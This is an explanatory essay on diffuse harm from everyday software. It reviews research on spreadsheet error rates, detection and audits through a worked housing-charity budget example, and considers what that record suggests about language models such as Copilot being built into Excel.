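# Diffuse harm from everyday software: what spreadsheet errors suggest about embedded language models

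## Diffuse harm, spreadsheets and embedded language models

Diffuse harm consists of many small losses spread over many people and places, with no single event that draws attention. Everyday office software can cause it because huge numbers of people do routine work in the same few programs and make small mistakes there. Spreadsheets are a good example to study because researchers have been measuring their users' errors since the 1980s. Software companies are now building language models into the same programs, and the record of errors involving these models is much shorter.

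In an invented but ordinary example of such an error, a housing charity looks after twelve buildings with 460 flats between them. Its maintenance manager lists each building's expected repair cost in rows 2 to 13 of column B of a spreadsheet. To add them up, she accidentally types =SUM(B2:B12) instead of =SUM(B2:B13), which leaves out the twelfth building and its £18,400 of roof work. The total is therefore £214,600 instead of £233,000. The cells below add a tenth for contingencies and divide the resulting budget by 460 to give a yearly service charge per flat, which comes out at £513.17 instead of £557.17.

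The manager looks over the sheet, and £214,600 seems about right for a year's repairs. The board approves the budget and sets the charge. In November the repair money runs out, the manager postpones the roof work, and the tenants on the top floor of the twelfth building live with a leak until spring. Nobody traces the leak to cell B14, because repair budgets run short for many reasons and a gap of £20,240 would not normally prompt an inquiry.

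One leaking roof is a small matter, but if thousands of organisations have a cell like B14 somewhere, the losses could add up to a large total that nobody ever sees. People do notice disasters, and they ask what caused them and often change the rules afterwards.

Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* between a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, and an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the word catastrophe only for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". That phrase is close to what diffuse harm means. But Kasirzadeh is writing about the end of civilisation, and the disruptions in her hypothesis reinforce one another.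 Spreadsheet errors may only add up, without leading to a collapse, and their combined harm can still be worth worrying about.

### How a spreadsheet carries an error

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each named by its column and row, so B14 is the cell in column B, row 14. A cell can hold a label, a typed number, or a formula that computes a value from other cells. The screen normally shows a formula's result rather than the formula itself, so a reader of the charity's sheet sees £214,600 and has to click on the cell to find out which rows the formula uses.

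A spreadsheet formula can refer to cells that contain other formulas, so when someone changes a number, the program recomputes every cell that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This recalculation is most of what makes a spreadsheet useful, but it also spreads errors. In the charity's sheet, the formulas for the contingency, the budget and the service charge are correct, but their results are wrong because they depend on B14.

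Copying spreads errors in another way. Suppose the manager wants next year's costs, and cell F1 holds a multiplier for inflation. She writes =B2*F1 in cell C2 and copies it down to row 13. The program shifts the addresses as it copies, so the formula in C3 becomes =B3*F2 and the one in C4 becomes =B4*F3. She wanted only the first address to shift, and writing $F$1 would have locked the second. If the cells under F1 are empty, the eleven copies show zero and she will probably notice, but if they hold the multipliers for other years, the copies show plausible wrong numbers.

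This makes errors awkward to count. The manager made one mistake in the copied column, and it appears in eleven cells. Researchers call this one error instance, however many cells it reached. They also use the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an original error, but studies differ on whether to count all cells or only those with formulas. The charity's first sheet has twelve typed numbers and four formulas, so its single wrong formula gives a rate of about 6% if all cells are counted and 25% if only formulas are. Two published rates can therefore differ widely even when the spreadsheets are equally bad.

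A spreadsheet is also non-agentic. It computes what its formulas specify and has no goals, so it has no reason to produce a wrong total or to hide one. Unless the program itself is faulty, any harm starts with a person's slip or misunderstanding that other people fail to catch. The comparison is interesting largely because much of the worry about AI concerns systems with aims of their own, and spreadsheet errors show how much damage ordinary mistakes can do in software that has none.

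### From an error to a harm

Four things had to happen before the top-floor tenants got wet. The manager made an error, she and the board missed it, the charity used the result to set a budget, and the money ran out before the roof was done. Preventing any one of these would have kept the tenants dry. For example, the board's treasurer might have added up the column by hand, or the charity might have had reserves.

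As a rough sum, for spreadsheets with at most one error each:

expected loss = number of spreadsheets × chance of an error × chance that people miss it × chance that they then use the result × average loss when they do

Each chance is conditional on the one before it. A check that catches half of the errors reduces the expected loss as much as an author who makes half as many, provided the errors it catches are as harmful as the ones it misses. Often they aren't, because a total that is wrong by a factor of ten is easier to notice than one that is wrong by 8%. The errors that survive a check are therefore probably smaller than the errors people make. The first term matters too, because a tool that halves the errors in each spreadsheet but doubles the number of spreadsheets leaves the total loss unchanged.

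An estimate of harm can be far too high if it leaves out the steps between an error and its consequences. To explain the definition of risk as an expected value, Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance that a language model gives incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get $5,000 per consultation. The example isn't meant as an estimate. If it were, it would assume that every piece of wrong advice got past the doctor, reached the patient, did harm and led to a claim.

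The last step is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count the errors volunteers make when building a spreadsheet, or plant errors and see who finds them. With a real spreadsheet, they can correct an error and see how much the result changes, which they call the error's quantitative impact. In the charity's spreadsheet, it was £44 per flat. That figure doesn't measure the harm, because every household paid £44 less than it should have and a few had damp homes for a winter. To work out whether the tenants lost overall, and by how much, researchers would need facts about the roof and the charity's reserves that aren't in the spreadsheet.

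### Language models inside Excel

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, formulas or computer code in answer to a written request, called a prompt. An embedded language model is built into ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or word processor, and used there for routine work. Its output can go straight into the file people are working on, and from there into whatever they use the file for.

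In August 2025 Microsoft announced an Excel function called COPILOT, which let users call a language model from a cell. A user could write =COPILOT("Summarize this feedback", A2:A20), and Excel would send the request and the contents of those cells to a model on Microsoft's servers and put the answer in the grid. Other cells could then use that answer like any other value.

On its support page for the function, Microsoft advised people to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and to keep the function's output out of financial reporting and legal documents. The function could return a different result each time Excel recalculated. Microsoft also expected to change the underlying model, so results might change over the months even if nobody edited the sheet. Checking a cell once therefore did not verify what it would show later. Microsoft recommended pasting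 the result back in as a fixed value. This stops the changes but also deletes the prompt, leaving nothing in the cell to show the next reader that a model produced the value.

The function never got past testing. Microsoft had planned a full launch for January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*, but announced in August 2026 that it would withdraw the function on September 14. Microsoft's notice, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), described the withdrawal as a way to streamline Copilot in Excel and directed users to the Copilot side pane, where they can type requests next to the sheet. The notice did not cite accuracy as a reason, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the function had been causing harm.

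Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) objected that a side pane is no substitute for a formula. A formula stays in the workbook, where it updates automatically and any reader can see it, whereas someone has to judge a chat reply and copy it into the sheet. That manual step may help prevent errors, because a person reads the model's output before it enters the sheet, but the side pane no longer always requires it. Copilot in Excel has chat, plan and edit modes, and in edit mode it changes the workbook directly, according to Microsoft's help page. The user can undo the changes, but nobody is required to read them first.

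Microsoft has been moving Copilot towards finance. In April 2026 it added the plan mode and a feature to help users understand Copilot's changes, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026). The June additions included reusable instructions called skills, direct connections to market data, and workbook rules that record a file's naming and formula conventions in a sheet that stays with the file, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft Copilot can now handle more of your finance work in Excel* (2026) also lists a clear record of what Copilot edited. Such a record could help with the second step, where people miss errors, if they read it. In October Microsoft added more than 25 further finance skills and partner-built plugins, including new accounting capabilities in Excel, as Bramwell (2026)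 reported in *Microsoft Touts New Accounting Capabilities for Copilot*. Microsoft's own finance staff use the tool for accounting, tax, compliance and treasury work, according to CFO Dive.

The help page, as it stood in December 2026, still advises against using Copilot "for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, legal, or medical topics". This advice can be reconciled with the finance features if Copilot prepares the figures and a person makes the decision. But the charity's board also made its own decision, using a number from a spreadsheet, so the advice helps only if somebody checks the figures first.

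### How many people use it, and how well it works

On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. Directions on Microsoft (2026) estimates that this is roughly 7% of the company's 450 million or more commercial Microsoft 365 customers. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial that, according to Microsoft, saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Microsoft gave no error rate on the call.

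Microsoft gave no new seat count in October, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, instead said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He added that 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode in which the software chooses the model.

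These numbers are only a rough guide to Copilot's use in spreadsheets because they cover all the office programs together. Someone with a paid seat may use Copilot for email and never open it in Excel, while many people without the paid add-on have standard access to it in Excel through an ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. The figures do show that embedding is past the pilot stage. In November 2026 Microsoft also put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot itself (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*).

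Quality is harder to judge from public statements. In the summer of 2025 customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Nadella had acknowledged that the models had not been good enough for real, complex Excel work, though companies had been paying for licences since November 2023. The two accounts are consistent, and they are a reason not to judge the current tool by its 2025 version. Both also describe failures that customers could see, and people who see that a tool can't do a job get annoyed and do it themselves. For diffuse harm, a tool that is right often enough for people to stop checking it is more worrying, because they can't report errors they don't notice.

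The spreadsheet record might be a good guide to embedded language models, or a misleading one. The files, offices and deadlines are the same, and boards still approve a total because it looks about right. The difference is who writes the formula. The charity's manager would now describe the sum she wants, Copilot would write the formula, and she would check it. Some parts of the spreadsheet record may therefore not carry over.

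## Laboratory experiments on making and missing errors

In laboratory experiments, people are much better at writing spreadsheet formulas than at finding the mistakes in them.

### Building a spreadsheet from a word problem

In a development experiment, volunteers read a short description of a business task and build a spreadsheet for it. Researchers who have already worked out the answer trace any wrong final figure back to the cell where the mistake started and count one error instance. A real company's budget has no answer key, so inspectors can count only the errors they find.

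The best-known word problem is about a wall. *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* calls it a benchmark for this kind of research and cites five earlier papers that used it.

 The same 2023 paper points out that this fairly simple task produces a wide range of mistakes.

In *Hitting the Wall* (1996), Raymond Panko, a business professor who has run or summarised much of this research, asked 72 business students to price a bid for a wall. The wall was 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, and would be built of either lava rock at $3 a cubic foot or brick at $2. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. Fringe benefits added 20% to wages, and the bid had to include a profit margin of 30% on top of cost. Panko wanted a problem that needed no accounting knowledge. On a five-point scale, 63% of the students rated its difficulty at 1 or 2.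 His own solution used 25 cells and gave bids of $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock.

Of the 72 students, 27 (38%) got the task wrong. They had 45 minutes and worked at home, but the result was similar for ten other students who worked in the laboratory, three of whom got it wrong. The 72 students made only 30 errors in total. Panko divided these by 1,800 cells (72 times the 25 cells in his solution) to get a cell error rate of 1.7%. Eleven of the errors came from forgetting that the crew had two people. This mistake halves the labour cost and lowers the brick bid to $998, which is less than the $1,056 it would cost to build the wall.

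Researchers often sort such errors into three types. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) defines all three. A mechanical error is a slip, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. In a logic error, the person chooses the wrong method or writes the wrong formula for the right one. In an omission, the person leaves out something the model should include, such as the other member of the crew. The students given the wall task made 17 omissions, 13 logic errors and no clear mechanical errors.

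The mix of error types depends heavily on the task. When 82 students built an income statement, 41% of their errors were mechanical, 28% were logic errors and 21% were omissions. Panko later attributed the many omissions in the wall task to its wording, which packs the crew size, the days and the hours into two short sentences. These experiments therefore can't show which type is most common in offices. Inspecting office files may not show it either. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) points out that a finished formula often doesn't show why it is wrong. For example, the charity manager's short SUM range could come from a slip of the mouse or a misunderstanding about which rows to include.

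### A few errors per hundred cells

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks, and found a mean cell error rate of 3.9%.

Panko compares this with base error rates, the long-run number of errors people make per 100 actions of a given kind. For simple but non-trivial mental work, such as writing, calculating or programming, the rate is usually between 1% and 5%. The programming figures rest on the most data. Four large collections, covering about 10,000 inspections of commercial code, found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Panko concludes that people, not spreadsheet programs, are error-prone, and that anyone who knew the research on human error could have predicted the spreadsheet results.

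The agreement is suggestive, though a fivefold range is easy to fall within, and a line of code is not the same unit as a cell. The 3.9% also averages very different measurements. A table in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) shows rates from about 1% to 21% in individual experiments. Some researchers counted errors in formula cells only, and one pair counted only cells that linked one sheet to another. Two studies, including the one with 21%, counted mistakes before people had a chance to correct them. *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) counts every cell, including headings, because a wrong heading can cause a wrong decision even when the arithmetic is right. Its author had accidentally reversed the column names in the solution to one of the tasks.

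"A few per cent" is probably as precise as this evidence allows. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) still gives roughly 1% to 5%, but it cites work from 2008, so the figure's continued use doesn't show that new studies have confirmed it.

Most of the volunteers were students, but experienced developers make errors too. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes an early experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error.

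Panko and his colleague Ralph Sprague used the wall task to compare people with different levels of experience. The cell error rate was 2.2% for 102 undergraduates, 2.1% for 26 MBA students with little or no development experience, and 1.1% for 17 MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Panko reports no significant difference and has elsewhere called the rates almost identical, which seems too strong. The experienced group's rate was about half the others', and with only 17 people a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Panko also reports that in other kinds of work, inexperienced people commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced ones. So experience probably helps, but someone who makes one error per hundred cells can still expect to get a large spreadsheet wrong.

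### From one cell to the whole spreadsheet

Suppose each cell has a chance p of containing an original error. The chance that a given cell is right is then 1 − p. If errors occur independently, the chance that n cells are all right is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of cells that the final figure depends on, which may be far fewer than the number on the sheet. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 22% for 25 cells and 63% for 100. With p at 3.9%, it is about 63% and 98% for the same numbers of cells. Panko overstated the chance in the 1996 paper when he wrote that a 1% rate over only ten or twenty cells makes an error almost certain. His formula gives 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

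For the wall, with p at 1.7% and n at 25, the formula predicts that 35% of the spreadsheets will be wrong, and 38% were. The match suggests that the errors were spread fairly evenly among the students, but it doesn't confirm the 1.7% rate, which comes from the same students.

If a few careless people made most of the errors, fewer spreadsheets would contain one at the same average error rate. For example, if half of people never made mistakes and the other half got 7.8% of cells wrong, the average would still be 3.9%, but only 43% of 25-cell spreadsheets would contain an error, instead of 63%. The share could never pass 50%, however long the spreadsheets were. The wall students' errors didn't fit this pattern. Almost all the wrong models had a single error, and students who made errors differed from those who didn't on only three of 36 questions about their background, confidence and views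 of the task, and only slightly.

Copied formulas break the independence assumption more seriously. In the charity's column for next year's costs, the manager wrote one formula and copied it into eleven more cells. Treating these as twelve independent chances at 3.9% gives a 38% risk of an error. But she wrote only one formula, so the risk would be about 4% if copying added no errors. Copying does add some, as her inflation multiplier showed, so the true figure is in between. A better n would be the number of distinct formulas, plus some allowance for copying. A sheet with thousands of formulas may have only a few dozen distinct ones, and using the larger number as n makes a likely error look certain.

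The formula also gives only the chance that something is wrong somewhere in the calculation, not whether the final figure is off by a penny or by half.

### Looking for errors

In a detection experiment, volunteers look for errors in a finished spreadsheet. Researchers usually plant, or "seed", the errors so that they know how many there are. Across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko found a mean detection rate of 60% for people checking alone. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes a typical one, in which 60 students looked for eight seeded errors under conditions meant to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, they found 63%.

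Catching 60% of errors protects large calculations less than it might seem. If people make errors in 3.9% of cells and a checker removes 60% of those errors, about 1.6% of cells are still wrong. The chance of at least one error falls from 63% to 33% for a result that depends on 25 cells, but only from 98% to 79% for one that depends on 100.

This sum assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and they aren't. Warren Anderson asked 65 people, with an average of 6.8 years' experience of spreadsheets, to inspect a sheet containing 15 seeded errors (Panko's summary counts 14). On average they found 37%. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give his results error by error, and these are some of them:

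| Seeded error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| Formula uses an incomplete range | 52% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a lookup function | 6% |
| Year-2000 date error | 2% |

The charity manager made the same kind of mistake, an incomplete range. About half of the checkers missed it even though their only task was to look for errors, whereas her board had a whole budget to discuss.

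Omissions are thought to be especially hard to find because a checker has to notice something that isn't there. Anderson's table doesn't show this, because the omitted variable was the error that most people found. But Panko reports that students in his 1999 experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors. He also describes a study by Carl Martin Allwood, who watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors.

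The students caught 83% of their slips in carrying out a calculation but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were only 9% of the errors they made but 29% of the errors left at the end. Perhaps Anderson's omission was easy to find because the variable was visible on the sheet and the formula didn't use it, whereas a cost that the author never thought of doesn't appear on the sheet at all.

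Researchers disagree about whether experience makes people better at finding errors. In a 1993 experiment, Dennis Galletta and colleagues had accountants and MBA students look for seeded errors. According to Panko, MBA students with more than 250 hours of development experience worked faster than those with little or none but did not find significantly more errors. But Powell and colleagues write that, in the same study, expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success.

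A later experiment supports the idea that experience helps. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, gave 47 professionals and students a spreadsheet with 42 seeded errors and recorded which cells they selected and changed. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%, a statistically significant difference. The professionals also took less time, averaging 28 minutes compared with the students' 36. They did better mainly on wrong formulas and broken business rules, while the two groups did about equally well on data-entry errors.

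The recordings also showed that both groups checked the first cell in a block of matching formulas and then paid much less attention to the rest. This saves time but works only if nobody has typed over any of the later cells.

Instructions may matter as much as skill in finding errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports that the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment corrected only 17% of clerical errors, such as misspelled labels, while students in an earlier study by Howe and Simkin found 66%. Panko suggests that nobody had told the professionals to look for clerical errors.

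Seeded errors are limited to those a researcher thinks of. Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define, such as a wrong cell address, and may leave out the misunderstandings that real authors have. Errors that authors make by accident are called natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko tested how well people find them, using 44 student spreadsheets that contained 97 natural errors. Different students each checked one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained errors, and found 54 of the 97, or 56%.

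That is close to the average for seeded errors, so seeding doesn't seem to have distorted the overall rate much. But most of the natural errors were planning errors, where the author had the wrong idea before typing anything, and the checkers found only 48% of these. They found 69% of the execution errors, where the author had the right idea but made a mistake typing it. There were only 16 execution errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

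People may be worst at checking their own work. After the wall experiment, Panko gave students 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors and handed their spreadsheets back. Of the 19 participants with a wrong answer, only three corrected it. The group was small, but the result makes sense, because someone who thinks the crew is one person will probably still think so on a second reading.

### Why people don't know their own error rate

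People make an error in every 25 cells or so and miss four in ten when they check, but they may not realize this because they notice only the errors they catch. Panko cites evidence that people get about 10% of formulas wrong as they enter them and correct at least half of these before they finish. Suppose the charity's manager makes ten mistakes in an afternoon and fixes six. She knows about only the six she fixed, so as far as she can tell she catches everything, and fixing errors can even make her more confident.

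Panko had 35 students work alone on a two-year income statement for a company selling microwave cookers, then asked each for the probability that they had made an error. The average answer was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. When he showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

In another experiment, 55 students estimated the chance of an error before and after building two spreadsheets. Their average estimate fell from 49% to 38%, although Panko had warned roughly half of them that many earlier students had got these tasks wrong. In the unwarned group, only 7% got both spreadsheets right.

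Bad arithmetic seems to be part of the problem. The same students guessed that they would make an error in 12.5% of cells, which is several times too high. At that rate, they would have about a 97% chance of making an error somewhere in the 25 cells of the wall problem, but they underestimated the chance for a whole spreadsheet, putting it at less than half.

There is less evidence about experienced people. Brown and Gould's nine developers rated themselves "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, but that rating, four on a five-point scale, is hard to convert into a probability. Research on other occupations suggests that experience isn't enough without feedback. Panko cites a study in which expert bridge players, who see how every hand turns out and go over it afterwards, judged their own chances well. Blackjack dealers, who don't need to analyse the hands they deal, judged no better than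 lay people. Most spreadsheet users are more like the dealers, because they find out about an error only when it causes trouble that someone traces back to the file. The charity, for example, never traced its leaking roof to a formula.

### What small tasks leave out

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets. Working spreadsheets are usually large, and teams build them over long periods and use them repeatedly, whereas one person builds an experimental spreadsheet in a single sitting. The error rate in working spreadsheets could be higher because a larger spreadsheet has more places for an error, or lower because a team has more chances to notice one.

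Panko, in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, also objects that researchers have used only a few tasks, that the wall task is so simple that people make very few errors on it, and that relying on students risks turning the field into "the science of sophomores". Students in the wall experiment also had little at stake. They got full credit for making their best effort, whatever their answer, while a builder who bids $998 loses money.

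Estimates by the human-error researchers Swain and Guttman, which Panko reproduces, suggest that moderately high stress doubles skilled workers' error rate on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that need diagnosis and decisions.

Word problems also begin with a blank sheet, but much office work consists of changing an old one. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to formulas when people insert, sort or move rows. They first asked five graduate students to predict how a range would change after someone inserted a row above, inside or below it. Only seven of the 15 answers were right, and nobody was right about a row directly above the range. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism is real. The charity might have taken on its twelfth building after the manager wrote the sum. If she had then inserted a row for it directly below the eleventh, Excel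 would have left that row out of the total and shown a warning on the cell. A development experiment would still have marked the formula as right, because it was correct when she wrote it.

The experiments also end when the volunteer hands in the file. At the charity, a surveyor might later have asked why the roof was missing from the budget. Some errors must come to light in this way, which would make the laboratory rates too high for spreadsheets that people have used for years. But further use can also introduce errors. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which Teo and Tan had students build a spreadsheet and later change some of its assumptions to see what would happen. On this second pass, the students corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions, but they made enough new errors to offset the gain.

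## Audits of working spreadsheets and interviews with their users

Inspectors who look for errors in working spreadsheets nearly always find some, but correcting an error often changes little or nothing.

In a field audit, outsiders inspect spreadsheets that an organisation uses in its work. An auditor at the housing charity could have seen that the sum in B14 stopped one row short, but if the manager had forgotten to list the twelfth building, the sheet would have looked correct.

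### Where the 94% comes from

Researchers and journalists often write that about 94% of spreadsheets contain errors. The number comes from a table that Panko has published in several versions. The 2016 version covers 85 files, about 80 of which had at least one error. Commercial auditors inspected 75 of the files: 30 at the consultancy Mercer, and 23 and 22 at the accounting firms Coopers and Lybrand and KPMG, respectively. British tax officers inspected seven. The other three were a telephone company's capital budget, which a team of three inspected, and two models that an auditor rebuilt in a different program. Panko writes that the inspections took several days per file.

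These files were not a random sample. Reviewing a large financial model can take from 25 hours to many hundreds, according to a report on London firms cited in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009), so companies probably pay for a review only when a lot of money depends on the model. The British tax officers could drop a file early if errors looked unlikely or unimportant, which probably left them with the suspicious ones. The bias could also run the other way, because people may already have checked a useful spreadsheet more closely than most. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) makes both points about Panko's samples.

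The files were also large. Mercer's 30 models averaged 2,182 distinct formulas each. If only one formula in a thousand were wrong, independently of the others, a model of that size would have an 89% chance of containing at least one error. A high share of large files can therefore contain errors even when the work is very careful, and that share can't be applied to a twenty-row budget.

The auditors also counted different things. Coopers and Lybrand counted spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, according to an earlier version of Panko's table. KPMG counted only major errors, which *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) defines as errors that could affect decisions based on the model. Both definitions are demanding, which makes the firms' results more worrying than a count of every slip would be. The 2008 paper gives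 KPMG's figure as 95% and Panko gives 91%, a difference of one model if both describe the same 22.

Mercer's auditors, by contrast, reviewed early drafts. On first review they raised issues about an average of 6.9% of the distinct formulas, and the developers then revised each model about six times before it was complete, as Powell and colleagues note in their review. Panko had earlier used the 6.9% as an error rate, although an issue may turn out to be only a question. That figure dominated his average of 5.2% for working spreadsheets, because Mercer's models made up 30 of the 43 files behind it. His 2016 table leaves out the 6.9% but keeps the 30 models. They hardly affect the overall share of files with errors, which would be about 91% without them.

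Including older audits changes the figure much more. An earlier tally by Panko, which included them, found errors in only 24% of 367 files. But 273 of those files were small-business tax returns, and the officials counted only errors that meant the business owed more tax. In another older audit, one person spent about two hours on each file. Panko had good reason to think such methods would miss most errors, and he based the 94% on later audits. Still, the gap between 24% and 94% shows how much the result depends on which errors auditors count and how thoroughly they check.

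In 2008, Powell and colleagues considered how common errors are and concluded that this was "simply not a question we can answer accurately at this time". Later reviews have mostly repeated an old number. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed 122 papers on spreadsheet quality but did not audit any spreadsheets themselves. Their introduction cites two earlier works for the claim that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. The following year, Slashdot's *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors* (2024) presented the number as a new finding and added the word "critical", although the audits in Panko's table were by then at least twenty years old.

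### Fifty files and a fixed procedure

The best-documented audits come from three researchers at Dartmouth College's business school. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes how their team inspected 50 completed spreadsheets from consulting companies, a bank, a college, a state agency, an energy firm and the web. The sample was much more varied than a collection of audit firms' clients, though it wasn't random either. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training in the procedure. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each file and couldn't ask its author what a formula was supposed to do.

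They found errors in 47 of the 50 files, again 94%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because this audit also counted risky formulas that gave the right answer. Numbers typed directly into formulas were the largest category, with 182 of the 483 error instances. If the charity's manager had written =B14*0.1 for contingencies instead of giving the 10% its own cell, the auditors might have counted it as an error. Her result would be the same, but someone who later raised the rate to 15% could easily overlook the formula.

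The 483 instances covered 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of all 270,722 formulas. According to Bradley and McDaid, only 0.87% of formulas gave a wrong result. The Dartmouth researchers themselves give a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error. Even 1.8% is less than half the 3.9% average from laboratory experiments.

Some of that gap may be real, since people find and fix errors as they use a file. But the Dartmouth auditors were also less likely to notice errors. They sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong, and only 13 of the 483 instances were omissions, which someone who doesn't know the business can hardly detect. If they found 60% of the wrong formulas, as people checking alone do in experiments, the true rate would be about 1.5%.

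Errors were also spread unevenly across files. Among the 47 spreadsheets with errors, the median had 41 error cells and the worst had 1,711, more than a third of all the error cells. One bad workbook can therefore change the average error rate substantially.

### What changed when researchers corrected the errors

An error rate doesn't show how much the errors matter. To measure that, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets with the help of the people who had built them. Five organisations each found five volunteers, who supplied one spreadsheet each. The researchers asked for files that were built in the past year and that the volunteer understood well, which may have favoured good ones.

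Two trained researchers inspected each file separately, pooled their findings and reviewed them with the file's author. They raised 381 issues, of which only 117 turned out to be errors. The other 264, nearly seven in ten, were poor practices or formulas that were right after all. This is a good reason to distrust audits that count issues without asking the author.

The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the numbers changed. Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but the right cell happened to contain the same number. They could calculate a percentage change for another 66 errors. The change was under 10% for 47 of these and over 100% for four. Of the 58 errors that did not involve percentages, 24 had an absolute impact below $10,000, and the largest impact was over $110 million.

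An error with no impact today can have one later. Suppose one of the charity's formulas uses the inflation multiplier for the wrong year, and both years' multipliers are 1.03. The error doesn't affect the forecast now, but it will if someone updates one of the multipliers without correcting the formula.

The measurements also depended on judgement. The researchers had expected most spreadsheets to produce a few key results, but many contained hundreds or thousands of final figures. They had to choose the most important affected cell and measure the change there. They also measured each error separately, so the measurements don't show whether several errors in one file added up or cancelled out.

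The organisations differed enormously:

| Organisation | Files with no errors | Files whose errors changed nothing | Files with a measurable impact | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm and manufacturer (10 files) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| First consulting company (5 files) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| College (5 files) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 70 |
| Second, small consulting company (5 files) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
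| All 25 files | 9 | 5 | 11 | 117 |

These counts come from the researchers' own file-by-file results. Bradley and McDaid also report nine files without errors, but they count ten files whose errors had a measurable impact and six whose errors changed nothing. They may have misclassified a file whose largest impact the researchers reported as a percentage instead of a dollar amount.

Of the 25 files, 14 had no known error that changed a result. That is much less alarming than the 94%, though five of the 14 came from one small firm whose spreadsheets the researchers called "works of art". Two of the college's files contained 66 of the 117 errors and more than half of those with a measurable impact, so the finding that most errors have small effects relies heavily on two workbooks.

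The researchers saw no sign that organisations take more care over spreadsheets with more at stake, although they didn't measure this. One of the best spreadsheets they audited scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given someone an awkward set of shifts, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed it. At a major financial firm, the spreadsheets that calculated billions of dollars of tax liabilities were "astonishingly complex" and error-prone. Complexity may explain part of the difference, because a company's taxes are harder to model than a clinic's rota, so the same amount of care would leave more errors.

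### What managers reported

An auditor can see how a formula affects a total but usually can't see how people use that total afterwards. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) analysed interviews with 45 executives, senior managers and analysts who use spreadsheet totals in government, companies and non-profit organisations. They recruited most interviewees through personal contacts because they wanted people who would talk openly about mistakes, and only one person they approached this way refused. Most interviewees worked in a single region, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

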